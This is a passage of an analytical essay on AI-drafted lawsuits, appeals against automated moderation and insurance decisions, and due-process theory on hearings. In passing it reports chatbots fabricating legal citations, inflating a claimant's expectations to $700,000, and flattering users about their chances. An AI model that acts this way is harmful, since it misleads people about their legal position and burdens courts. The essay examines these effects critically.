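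A more serious measurement problem is that a detector's results can depend heavily on its settings. *Detection Objection*, a paper by Stanford researchers, found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara, California, depending on how it was set, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026). Legal writing is repetitive and uses a narrow vocabulary, which gives a detector less evidence for telling AI writing from human writing.

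The Stanford researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found fictitious citations, a strong sign of AI writing. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined, up from almost none in 2022. People who leave invented cases in their filings are probably careless users, so this method could miss people who edit what the chatbot gives them. The exact level of AI use is uncertain, but the Stanford study, Shah and Levy and Cohen-Sasson all found a steep rise.

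Evidence that litigants use AI does not show that they sued because of it. Georgetown Law suggests two other reasons for suing. One is economic hardship, since American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. The other is that federal agencies have cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving individuals to bring their own cases.

Debt explains the pattern poorly. People who fall behind on their debts usually become defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Weaker enforcement is a more plausible explanation for 2025, when filings rose by about 10,000, but the increase had begun two years earlier.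 AI is probably a large part of the explanation, but it reached everyone at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of courts to use as a comparison.

A surge of lawsuits in Vermont shows how AI can combine with other causes. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that people without lawyers filed over 1,100 cases there in 2024, compared with roughly 45 in a typical year before 2022. A viral Reddit post taught immigration applicants to sue to make the immigration agency act on their delayed applications. It told them to draft the lawsuit with Microsoft's Copilot, pay a lawyer $150 to polish it and file it in Vermont, whose federal court had a reputation for speed. The post appeared in December 2024, too late to explain most of that year's increase, though the tactic may already have been spreading. These applicants sued because the agency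 was slow, and they chose a fast court, whereas in Priest's theory delay discourages people from suing.

There is less evidence from state courts, which hear over 90% of American cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court administrators did not know whether AI had caused the increase. If it had, the users may have been companies rather than people without lawyers. Contract cases include debt collection, and Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies use AI to file those claims in bulk.

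### Wider access and overload

Some of the people who go to court because of AI have good cases. In December 2025, Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court issued an order in favor of Amr Abouelmagd in an international custody dispute with his ex-wife. Neither had a lawyer, and Abouelmagd had used ChatGPT to help write his motions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). One success is little evidence of how the typical case goes, but more people do seem to be getting something. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals, which also take up judges' time, rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500.

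AI can also make a case easier to decide. Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those that litigants write themselves. She usually understands the argument better, though she has to watch for invented cases. Kim reports that many other judges agree. Self-represented people used to send some courts nearly unreadable handwritten pages, and judges had to work out what they meant.

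That saving comes with added work, because someone has to check the citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. They also planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs to test whether AI could do the checking. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, caught 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It took about 15 steps per excerpt. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that limited access to commercial legal databases held back even the best systems, and a self-represented opponent often can't afford those databases.

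Bad advice can also prolong a dispute. Another magistrate judge, Allison Goddard, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop and, apparently because of ChatGPT, wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth. A plaintiff who overestimates a claim will turn down a reasonable settlement, so a case that might have ended early takes up more of the court's time.

The invented agency shows why wider access may not lead to more corrected mistakes. Suppose chatbots persuade people to appeal against 10% of the 38,000 wrong decisions that now go uncontested each year, but only 1% of the 932,000 right ones. That adds 3,800 good appeals and 9,320 bad ones, raising the total from 30,000 to 43,120. The share of appeals that deserve to succeed falls from 40% to about 37%, so the tribunal's results would look almost the same.

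But the tribunal can still hear only 20,000 cases. If it chooses them at random, it will now correct about 7,300 wrong decisions a year instead of 8,000. Although more people with good claims appeal, fewer get a correction because the extra bad appeals take up hearings. To hear everyone, the tribunal would have to decide each case in less than half the time it takes now. Clearer writing might save some of that time, but there is no evidence in the judges' accounts that it would save that much.

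Wider access and overload are both effects of the increase in filing, and a tribunal's capacity largely determines which matters more. A tribunal with time to spare could hear the additional good claims with little effect on anyone else. One already overloaded would have to expand, choose its cases better or discourage some people from filing.

### Fees, limits and redesigned forms

Governments can quickly discourage filing. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added an obstacle for applicants in 14 of the 84 cases. But an obstacle rarely separates good claims from bad ones, and it tends to deter people who are poor, vulnerable or unused to computers.

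Fees are the most familiar obstacle to filing. Australia's government considered reintroducing them for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. A fee reduces the number of requests but does little to shorten them. It also favours large claims over strong ones. A $200 fee would deter someone with a 50% chance of winning $300, whose claim is worth $150 on average, but not someone with a 5% chance of winning $5,000, whose claim is worth $250.

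If winners get the fee back, a claimant who cares only about the money files when pa is greater than (1 − p)F, where p is the chance of winning, a is the award and F is the fee. With a refundable fee of $280, the claimant with the small, strong claim files because the expected award is $150 and the expected loss in fees is $140. The claimant with the large, weak claim does not file, since the expected loss is $266 and the expected award is $250. This works only for people who can pay $280 upfront and have a realistic idea of their chances, which a flattering chatbot may not give them. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. Fees would also have to be high to stop a surge, since federal courts already charge $405 and their self-represented cases still nearly doubled.

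A tribunal that receives a 4,000-page letter has an obvious reason to want a word limit, but people who use chatbots can shorten a text in seconds. The limit would be harder on people who write their own appeals and those with complicated cases, who may leave out the fact that matters. Limiting only the opening statement, and letting people add evidence later, would do less harm.

Identity checks can stop one person from filing under many names, and they let an agency enforce a cap on requests per person. They are useful against organised campaigns, such as the mass challenges to voter registrations that Schmitz and colleagues recorded in the United States. They help much less when thousands of people file one claim each, which seems to be the main pattern in federal courts. In Cohen-Sasson's comparison, 79% of the AI-style complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample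 before. Checks also shut out people who lack identity documents or can't use the online system, unless they can prove who they are another way.

Filing bans have the same limitation, because they apply to people who have already filed repeatedly. In one such case, according to TechSpot, the chief federal judge in Minnesota ordered that a litigant's further filings be "shredded without any additional notice". A ban can spare a court a great deal of work from one person without restricting anyone else's access, but it could also block a valid claim that the person brings later. Requiring a judge's permission for each new case would leave a way to bring such a claim, though the court would have to read each request.

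Legislators can also restrict the chatbots. A New York bill would bar them from impersonating lawyers, even if they tell users they are machines. An insurer, Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence and helped a woman reopen a settled case with frivolous filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim. If such measures made chatbots refuse legal questions, they would mainly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, who would have no more help than they had before 2022. Making companies liable for bad advice could instead encourage them to improve it. In the Netherlands, a narrower reform addressed a commercial incentive by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

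Redesigned forms are the most promising measure for a benefits tribunal, because they can reduce the work on each case without turning anyone away. A form might come pre-filled with what the agency already knows and have fields for the finding the claimant disputes and the relevant evidence. A caseworker could then see immediately what the appeal is about, whether a person or an AI wrote the answers. Some people's problems won't fit the fields, so the form needs space for an explanation, and people without internet access need a paper version.

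The evidence that forms reduce AI-written text is limited. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of AI-style complaints rose by 4.3 percentage points among complaints filed on court templates and 13.9 points among the rest, but the templates' fixed wording may have hidden some of the AI text. Major redesigns can take years and often need new legislation. Schmitz and colleagues classed the response in 13 of their cases as redesign, and all the changes were small, such as a South Korean service for checking that a case number is real. A good form also makes it easier to appeal, so a tribunal that introduces one should expect more cases even as each takes less time.

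## Appeals: what content moderation shows about which errors are contested

Even when appealing is easy, a tribunal sees only the decisions that somebody chose to challenge. The public figures on content moderation, in which online platforms remove or restrict posts, accounts and product listings, are unusually detailed. They cover how many people appeal and what happens next. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, hear appeals against them and cooperate with independent bodies that review disputes.

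### From a moderation decision to outside review

A platform that restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons and file a copy, without personal details, in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database received 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day.

Most of these statements probably had nothing to do with speech. Maynard's blog post *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, which is based on the official data, found that Google Shopping had filed the large majority of all statements, almost entirely for product listings it had removed as outside the marketplace's scope. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in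 the second half of 2025. If they filed at the same rate in 2026, they accounted for about a sixth of the 3.8 billion.

The database classes 43% of the statements as fully automated decisions, but platforms supply these labels themselves and apply them inconsistently. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although they describe extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual despite making them almost instantly. The true share is probably higher than the labelled share, at least on social media.

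Users can appeal moderation decisions to the platform for free. They did so 165 million times in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated from the platforms' reports that they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. Rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN, with TikTok at 46.2%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes.

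Users who are still unhappy can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. There are nine, and they charge users little or nothing because the platforms pay. They normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions don't bind the platform. Users submitted only 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 1,800 appeals that platforms had rejected. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in those six months, 85.5% of them against the platform.

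Many users don't know that these bodies exist. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, recalls in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024. Others bring disputes that the bodies can't hear. User Rights, a German body, rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. It rejected about half of the rejected cases because they fell outside the DSA's provisions on such disputes.

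Meta's Oversight Board is separate from the DSA system and takes appeals from around the world. In 2024, the latest year with annual figures, it received 558,235 appeals and decided 65 cases. The Board says 25% of the appeals, or about 140,000, came from Europe. Since so many Europeans took complaints beyond Meta's own process, the small number of out-of-court disputes is unlikely to mean that users are satisfied. The Board's influence beyond its 65 cases depends on its recommendations, and Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

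### Winning by default

In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with Meta's rules. The Centre's staff looked at the picture and overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

Appeals Centre Europe decides most of its cases without reviewing the content. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within the Centre's remit and included enough information. The Centre made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them (72%), the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

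The Centre decided about 83% as many eligible disputes as it received, even though monthly arrivals rose ninefold between the first month and the last. By this usual measure it was nearly keeping up, but the figure is 23% if only the cases that somebody examined are counted.

The difference depends largely on who holds the evidence. After accepting a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content and waits up to 30 days. If the disputed post is still online, staff can follow the user's link and read it themselves, but they can't do that with a deleted post or a suspended account.

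| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decided after review of the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content left online | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

To review a suspension, the Centre asks for the last post that led to it. Meta supplied that post in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. They may not always be stalling, since Eder, Russo and colleagues note in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. An Austrian body reported that a complex process for connecting with platforms had hindered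 cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

A user who wins by default may still have a suspended account, because platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to carry out their decisions. The user can't enforce a default decision from the Centre, whereas a creditor who wins a default judgment in an American court usually can. A default decision also contains no finding that the post was acceptable, so it gives the platform no reason to change its mind and gives the user little to show a court.

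Even a full review often fails to change what a platform does. Three civil society groups brought the Centre more than 1,000 disputes about hate speech and similar posts that platforms had left online. The Centre reviewed the posts and overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions, but it knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform complied. User Rights keeps better records of what happens afterwards. Eder and colleagues, two of whom work at User Rights, report that complainants got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% against LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

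More reviewers would not solve either problem. RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025 the Centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube, because the company had sent it no content. Suppose the invented benefits agency failed to send its files in 72% of appeals. The tribunal could then examine only 8,400 of the 30,000 cases it receives each year. Its existing members have time to decide 20,000, so more than half of that time would go unused, and a larger budget would not help them decide more cases. The tribunal would need the power to make the agency produce its files and the power to make it obey the result.

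Default wins also help explain why platforms lose 85.5% of out-of-court disputes. The Centre's users succeeded 88% of the time if its default decisions count as wins, but 59% of the time when staff saw the content. The 59% is also biased, because it covers only disputes in which the evidence was available. Nearly half of those were about posts that a platform had left online after someone reported them as hate speech. The Centre overturned 70% of the platforms' decisions on these posts, but only 35% of the few suspensions it could examine. If it had seen the content in the other suspension cases, the overall share of decisions it overturned might have been much lower.

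### Errors that nobody is told about

A platform can wrongly remove a post or wrongly leave one up. When it wrongly removes one, it normally notifies the person who posted it, who then knows what happened and has a reason to object. When it misses a threat or a scam, it makes no decision and notifies no one, so someone has to find the post and report it before there is anything to appeal.

The platforms' own figures suggest that automated moderation can miss more posts that break the rules than it wrongly acts on. Facebook reports that its system has a precision of 96%, meaning that 96% of the posts it acts on break the rules. Its recall is 52%, meaning that it catches about half of the posts that break them. If both figures describe the same posts, then for every 100 posts the system acts on, four break no rules, and it misses about 89 other violations. Human moderators and user reports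 may catch some of those later. Most other platforms report a smaller gap between the two measures, and TikTok puts its recall at 94%. But YouTube reports a recall close to zero for content posted by users, according to the platforms' figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

Organisations partly make up for the lack of notices by searching for bad posts. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit called Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of them by the time it reported, and it overturned Meta's decision in every one. Such campaigns uncover errors that individuals would never contest, but only on the subjects a group chooses to search for. The Centre therefore has far more evidence about hate speech than about scams, where it had reviewed and decided just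 45 cases about posts left online.

The design of a reporting form also affects the number of appeals. Meta has agreed to let EU users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram in two clicks, to settle a DSA case and avoid a fine (Stanciuc 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). If reports rise as a result, appeals against rejected reports will probably rise too, even if Meta's moderation gets no worse.

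### What a reversal rate can prove

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered the classic explanation of why tried cases differ from other disputes. (This is the same George Priest who later argued that delay limits demand.) They considered a plaintiff and a defendant who can either settle or go to trial, and who each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. The two sides go to trial when:

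P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling and J is the amount at stake. If $10,000 is at stake, a trial costs $4,000 and a settlement costs $1,000, the case will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. A plaintiff who expects a 70% chance of winning will go to trial against a defendant who puts that chance at 30%. If the evidence is overwhelming, the estimates will be close and the case will settle.

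Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* illustrates this with two people whose readings of the facts differ by one standard deviation of their typical error. When one of them thinks the case is evenly balanced, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 34 percentage points. When the case clearly favours the defendant, the same disagreement makes their estimates differ by only about two points. Priest and Klein concluded that if both sides had equal stakes and could predict trials very accurately, plaintiffs would win about half of the cases that reached trial, whatever share of all disputes they deserved to win.

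Klerman and Lee reviewed the research since 1984 and found strong support for selection but much less for the 50% prediction. In one study of medical malpractice, experts read the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims in which they found a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without one. Trial results alone would therefore have made malpractice claims look weaker than they were. The 50% prediction depends on nearly every dispute settling, but only about two-thirds of disputes settle in the United States, and often 20% or fewer settle in other countries.

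Appeals against moderation or benefits decisions rarely involve bargaining, so which cases get reviewed depends mostly on who decides to file. Platforms do sometimes back down at the start of an out-of-court dispute, which is similar to settling. At User Rights, one platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. If a platform concedes its obvious mistakes, reviewers are left with harder cases and may overturn fewer of its decisions than those of a platform that concedes nothing.

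The invented agency shows how much the decision to file matters. Its tribunal would find that 40% of appeals deserve to succeed, although only 5% of all decisions are wrong. If the tribunal decides every appeal correctly, the two rates are related by:

R/(1 − R) = k × e/(1 − e)

R is the reversal rate, e is the error rate, and k is how many times more likely people are to contest a wrong decision than a right one. At the agency, people contest 24% of wrong decisions and about 1.9% of right ones, so k is about 12.7. The tribunal can't observe k, because it never learns how many uncontested decisions were wrong. In every row of the following table, people contest 30,000 of the million decisions, and 12,000 of those appeals deserve to succeed.

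| Value of k | Error rate | Share of errors never contested |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 90% |
| 12.7 | 5% | 76% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 9% |

A reversal rate of 40% could therefore come from a fairly accurate system whose mistakes are nearly all appealed, or from a very inaccurate one whose victims mostly don't appeal. The number of reversals is more informative than the rate, because it sets a minimum for the number of errors. If the tribunal heard all 30,000 appeals and correctly reversed 12,000 decisions, at least 1.2% of the agency's million decisions were wrong.

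The same calculation casts doubt on one of TikTok's figures. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation and about 259 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. At that precision, about 6.2 million of those actions would have been mistakes. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal in the same period, which would imply that users caught more mistakes than TikTok made. Some of the appeals may have concerned reports that TikTok had rejected or decisions that people had made, and TikTok may also have reversed some correct decisions. If none of these explains the gap, its precision is lower than it reports.

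Reversal rates are more useful for comparisons, provided that the same sorts of people appeal in each case. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's view that trial results reveal nothing about the law or the people applying it, because selection is only partial. If one platform's reversal rate doubled in a month with no change in its users, rules or appeal form, it would be reasonable to suspect a software fault. Comparing SHEIN with YouTube is much harder. A shop may be able to correct a listing and have it restored, which would count as a reversal even if the removal was right. YouTube suspended users from its complaint system about 1.5 million times in six months for making manifestly unfounded complaints, so its low reversal rate may be partly due to a large number of hopeless appeals. It could also mean that YouTube is reluctant to admit mistakes.

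### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has the same problem with higher stakes. Nearly all members of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, need the insurer's approval (prior authorization) before some kinds of treatment. Insurers may use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

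Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization determinations in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

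KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the six largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. That reversal rate is lower than in older figures, but the new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent appeals, so the rate may not have fallen.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the information it had, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. Medicare Advantage plans also have a reason to give in. If a plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's official quality rating. Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed denials in two other kinds of American health coverage that lack this automatic review: 47%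 in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federally run insurance marketplace.

Government inspectors found large differences between types of care, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises.

| Care requested after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that won approval |
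|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Patients refused a place in a skilled nursing facility were the least likely to appeal and almost always won when they did. One explanation is selection, where only the strongest cases are appealed. But selection alone can't explain the differences between insurers. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, the lowest win rate of any insurer in KFF's comparison. Another explanation for the nursing cases is that insurers routinely refuse care they know they should cover because few patients will object. Insurers could also be conceding cases they could win, to avoid independent review. Someone would have to read the case files to tell which explanation is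 right.

Even if insurers decided every appeal in 2024 correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every uncontested denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. Checking a few thousand uncontested denials at random would narrow this range at once, rather than slowly as more appeals would.

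## The right to an individual hearing

Long queues and uncorrected mistakes harm the people caught up in them. A more serious charge is that they violate a right, and the argument for that charge runs as follows:

1. People seriously affected by a decision are owed a hearing.
2. A hearing requires deliberation by a human being.
3. People contest more automated decisions than human beings can hear.
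4. So many people are denied what they are owed.

If the argument is sound, a government wrongs people when it automates decisions faster than its tribunals can review them, even if the software is accurate. Each of the three premises is true of only some decisions, and the conclusion follows only for decisions where all three are true.

### Individual cases and general rules

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law", which normally includes notice and a chance to respond. Courts set one limit on this right in two tax disputes from Denver.

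In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the adjoining land. It invited written objections and promised to hear them, then set the charges without a hearing. The Court held that the owners were entitled to support their objections with argument and evidence. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a state board had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without hearing anyone. The Court allowed the increase because it isn't practical to give everyone a direct voice in a rule that applies to more than a few people.

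An owner might know something about one lot that the city had missed, such as how little the paving had improved it, but no single owner had special evidence about a citywide rise.

A challenge to an automated system can dispute a general rule or a fact about one person. Suppose the invented agency's model wrongly counts student loans as income, and 5,000 people lose benefits. They all object to the same general rule, so 5,000 separate hearings about it would waste time. But if the agency has confused someone with a namesake, the dispute is about a fact that nobody can settle without looking at that person's file.

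People usually have a political remedy against a bad general rule. The law professor Aziz Huq points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that legislation can drastically change someone's rights without giving them any individual say. But voters can at least read a statute and campaign against it. They can't campaign against a rule in a model that an agency bought from a contractor and never published. People may first learn of such a rule through an individual appeal.

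### Weighing a hearing against its cost

The main American test of how much procedure a person is due comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. He disputed this in writing, but the payments stopped. He could have asked for an oral hearing afterwards, but the decision would have come more than a year after the cut-off. He argued that the hearing had to come first, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in 1970.

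The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure (along with how much extra procedure would reduce it), and the public cost. Put crudely, an extra safeguard is worthwhile when:

Δp × H > C

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful loss, H is the harm done by that loss and C is the safeguard's cost per case. The Court used no formula and left the weighing to judgment.

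Eldridge lost. The Court thought the harm was usually limited, because successful claimants receive back pay and because disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need. It thought the risk of error was fairly low, because the decisions rested mostly on medical reports and recipients could see their files and reply in writing. It also thought the cost would be substantial, since most people would ask for a hearing if their payments continued until it took place. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the argument about limited harm speculative. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

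The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases were counted, and the Court gave these figures little weight. It said that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But contested decisions can be wrong much more often than decisions in general. At the invented agency, 5% of all decisions are wrong, compared with 40% of contested ones. Suppose each wrong decision does $10,000 of harm and a hearing would always prevent it. The average hearing would then be worth $500 if every decision got one, and $4,000 if only contested decisions did. A hearing that costs $1,500 would therefore pass the test only if it were limited to people who object, and only while more than 15% of their objections were justified.

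The ruling in *Mathews* concerned when Eldridge should get his hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the government must provide some form of hearing before anyone finally loses property, so the first premise still holds as a right to be heard at some point. The length of a wrongful deprivation also counts as part of the private interest, so a procedure that was lawful when appeals took a year might become unlawful if a growing backlog stretches them to three. *Adaptable Due Process* similarly argues that courts may need to weigh the factors again in welfare cases, because agencies now cut off benefits through automated decisions that recipients struggle to challenge, and legal aid has shrunk.

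The constitutional test usually gives a different result for a removed post. It binds governments, not private platforms, but it is still a useful guide. For most posts the loss is small, though speech has no equivalent of back pay. A post about Sunday's election is worthless if the platform restores it two months later. A trader who loses an account may lose an income, much as Eldridge did. Software can miss a joke or a quotation, but a sentence of explanation from the user may be enough to correct the mistake, so an oral hearing would rarely add much.

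The number of staff needed depends heavily on what counts as a hearing. EU users made 165 million appeals to platforms in about two years. Giving each one ten minutes of human review would take roughly 8,600 full-time staff, while an hour each would take about 52,000. The test supports a notice, a reason and a quick second look for an ordinary post, and something closer to a real hearing when a platform closes an account that someone depends on for a living.

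Soon after the ruling, the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the test concentrates on technique and neglects the values that due process is meant to protect. In the formula above, H could include the humiliation of losing an income without anyone listening, but the formula doesn't show how much that matters.

### Judging the system instead of the case

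Mashaw's own account of those values gave hearings a smaller place than a lawyer might expect. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) examined how the Social Security Administration decided disability claims, and asked what makes such a process acceptable. Halliday and Scott, in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, summarise the three models he found among the agency's critics. Under "bureaucratic rationality", the legislature has already decided who deserves help, and officials should apply its choices accurately, consistently and cheaply. "Professional treatment" resembles medicine, where an expert uses judgment to meet a client's needs. "Moral judgment" resembles a court, which gives people an equal chance to argue about what they deserve. Mashaw found all three attractive but thought they competed. For example, a caseworker who bends a rule to help one client makes the agency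 less consistent.

Bureaucratic rationality suits an agency with millions of claims. According to *Overcoming Gridlock*, the Social Security Administration put Mashaw's ideas into practice with its "grid" regulations, which made disability claim assessments more systematic.

If better design cut the invented agency's error rate from 5% to 4%, the agency would make 10,000 fewer wrong decisions a year, more than the 8,000 its tribunal corrects. About 7,600 of the people spared a wrong decision would never have appealed. The tribunal would also receive about 2,200 fewer cases, though at 27,800 it would still be overloaded.

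Evelyn Douek takes a similar view of online speech in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court applying rules to one post after another, and so keep giving users more rights of appeal. Since the scale makes real adjudication impossible, the result is "accountability theatre". Douek wants regulators to look at the choices a platform makes before any particular case arises, such as how confident the software must be before it removes something. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) discusses Facebook's automated ban on advertisements for masks during the pandemic, which caught volunteers as well as profiteers. A stricter filter catches more of both, and the company chooses that balance before any volunteer can appeal.

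On this view, people are owed a well-designed system, and hearings matter to the extent that they improve it. If that is right, the first premise does not hold as a general claim. But Mashaw's theory gives less support for abolishing appeals than it might seem to, because, as Halliday and Scott note, he was writing about how agencies make their initial decisions, and rights of redress are a separate matter.

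People who study platforms also resisted Douek's argument. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for two decades, and that individual decisions are part of any such system. Klonick warned that users could lose procedural protections that took years to win if the two approaches were treated as alternatives, and worried about enforcement by a new government agency overseeing how platforms moderate speech. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, favour regulating whole systems and also giving individuals a right to contest AI decisions.

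### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose an agency tells a claimant that its model is the most accurate in the world. That is a good reason to keep the model, but it does not answer a claimant who says the agency has made a mistake about them, because the benefit to other claimants does not compensate the person it has wronged. Respect for that person's dignity seems to require at least that somebody consider the objection and reply to it.

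A claimant needs reasons to know what to dispute, and a court needs them to check the decision. An official who has to write them may also notice that an argument is weak. Software can write reasons that serve the claimant and the court, but the official may then miss the weak argument. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then draft a recommendation with its own analysis for a human referee to sign or revise. At that pace, a referee could issue 36 times as many rulings. The claimant would receive written reasons, but the referee who signed them might never have considered them.

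People care about being heard even when they lose. Huq describes research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people who get a chance to speak to an official are more likely to obey the law afterwards. Other researchers challenged this evidence in 2017. People who already trust officials may be more inclined both to call a procedure fair and to comply, so the hearing itself might have little effect. A hearing that soothed people without ever changing an outcome would be an example of Douek's theatre. The findings are more useful as a warning that a procedure can seem fair to its designers but not to its users. *Re-Claiming Disability* (2018), a study of Americans claiming Social Security benefits, found a close link between how disabled people understand their own identity and how fair they think the process is.

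The most practical objection to judging a system by its error rate is that an average can hide a very high error rate in a small group. Suppose 20,000 of the invented agency's million decisions concern people with a rare illness, and the model gets 40% of them wrong. The error rate for everyone else would be 4.3%, and the overall rate would still be 5%. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would include only about 20 of these people. An auditor who knew about the illness could sample their cases separately, but the agency might learn of the problem only because a few of them appealed and explained it. So even someone who cares only about the system as a whole has a reason to keep individual appeals.

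Scarce hearings can also go to the wrong people. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which automated systems handle most people in bulk and humans handle a select few. A platform with a low average error rate could still take less care over a decision that affects an ordinary user's livelihood than over one about a celebrity's holiday photos.

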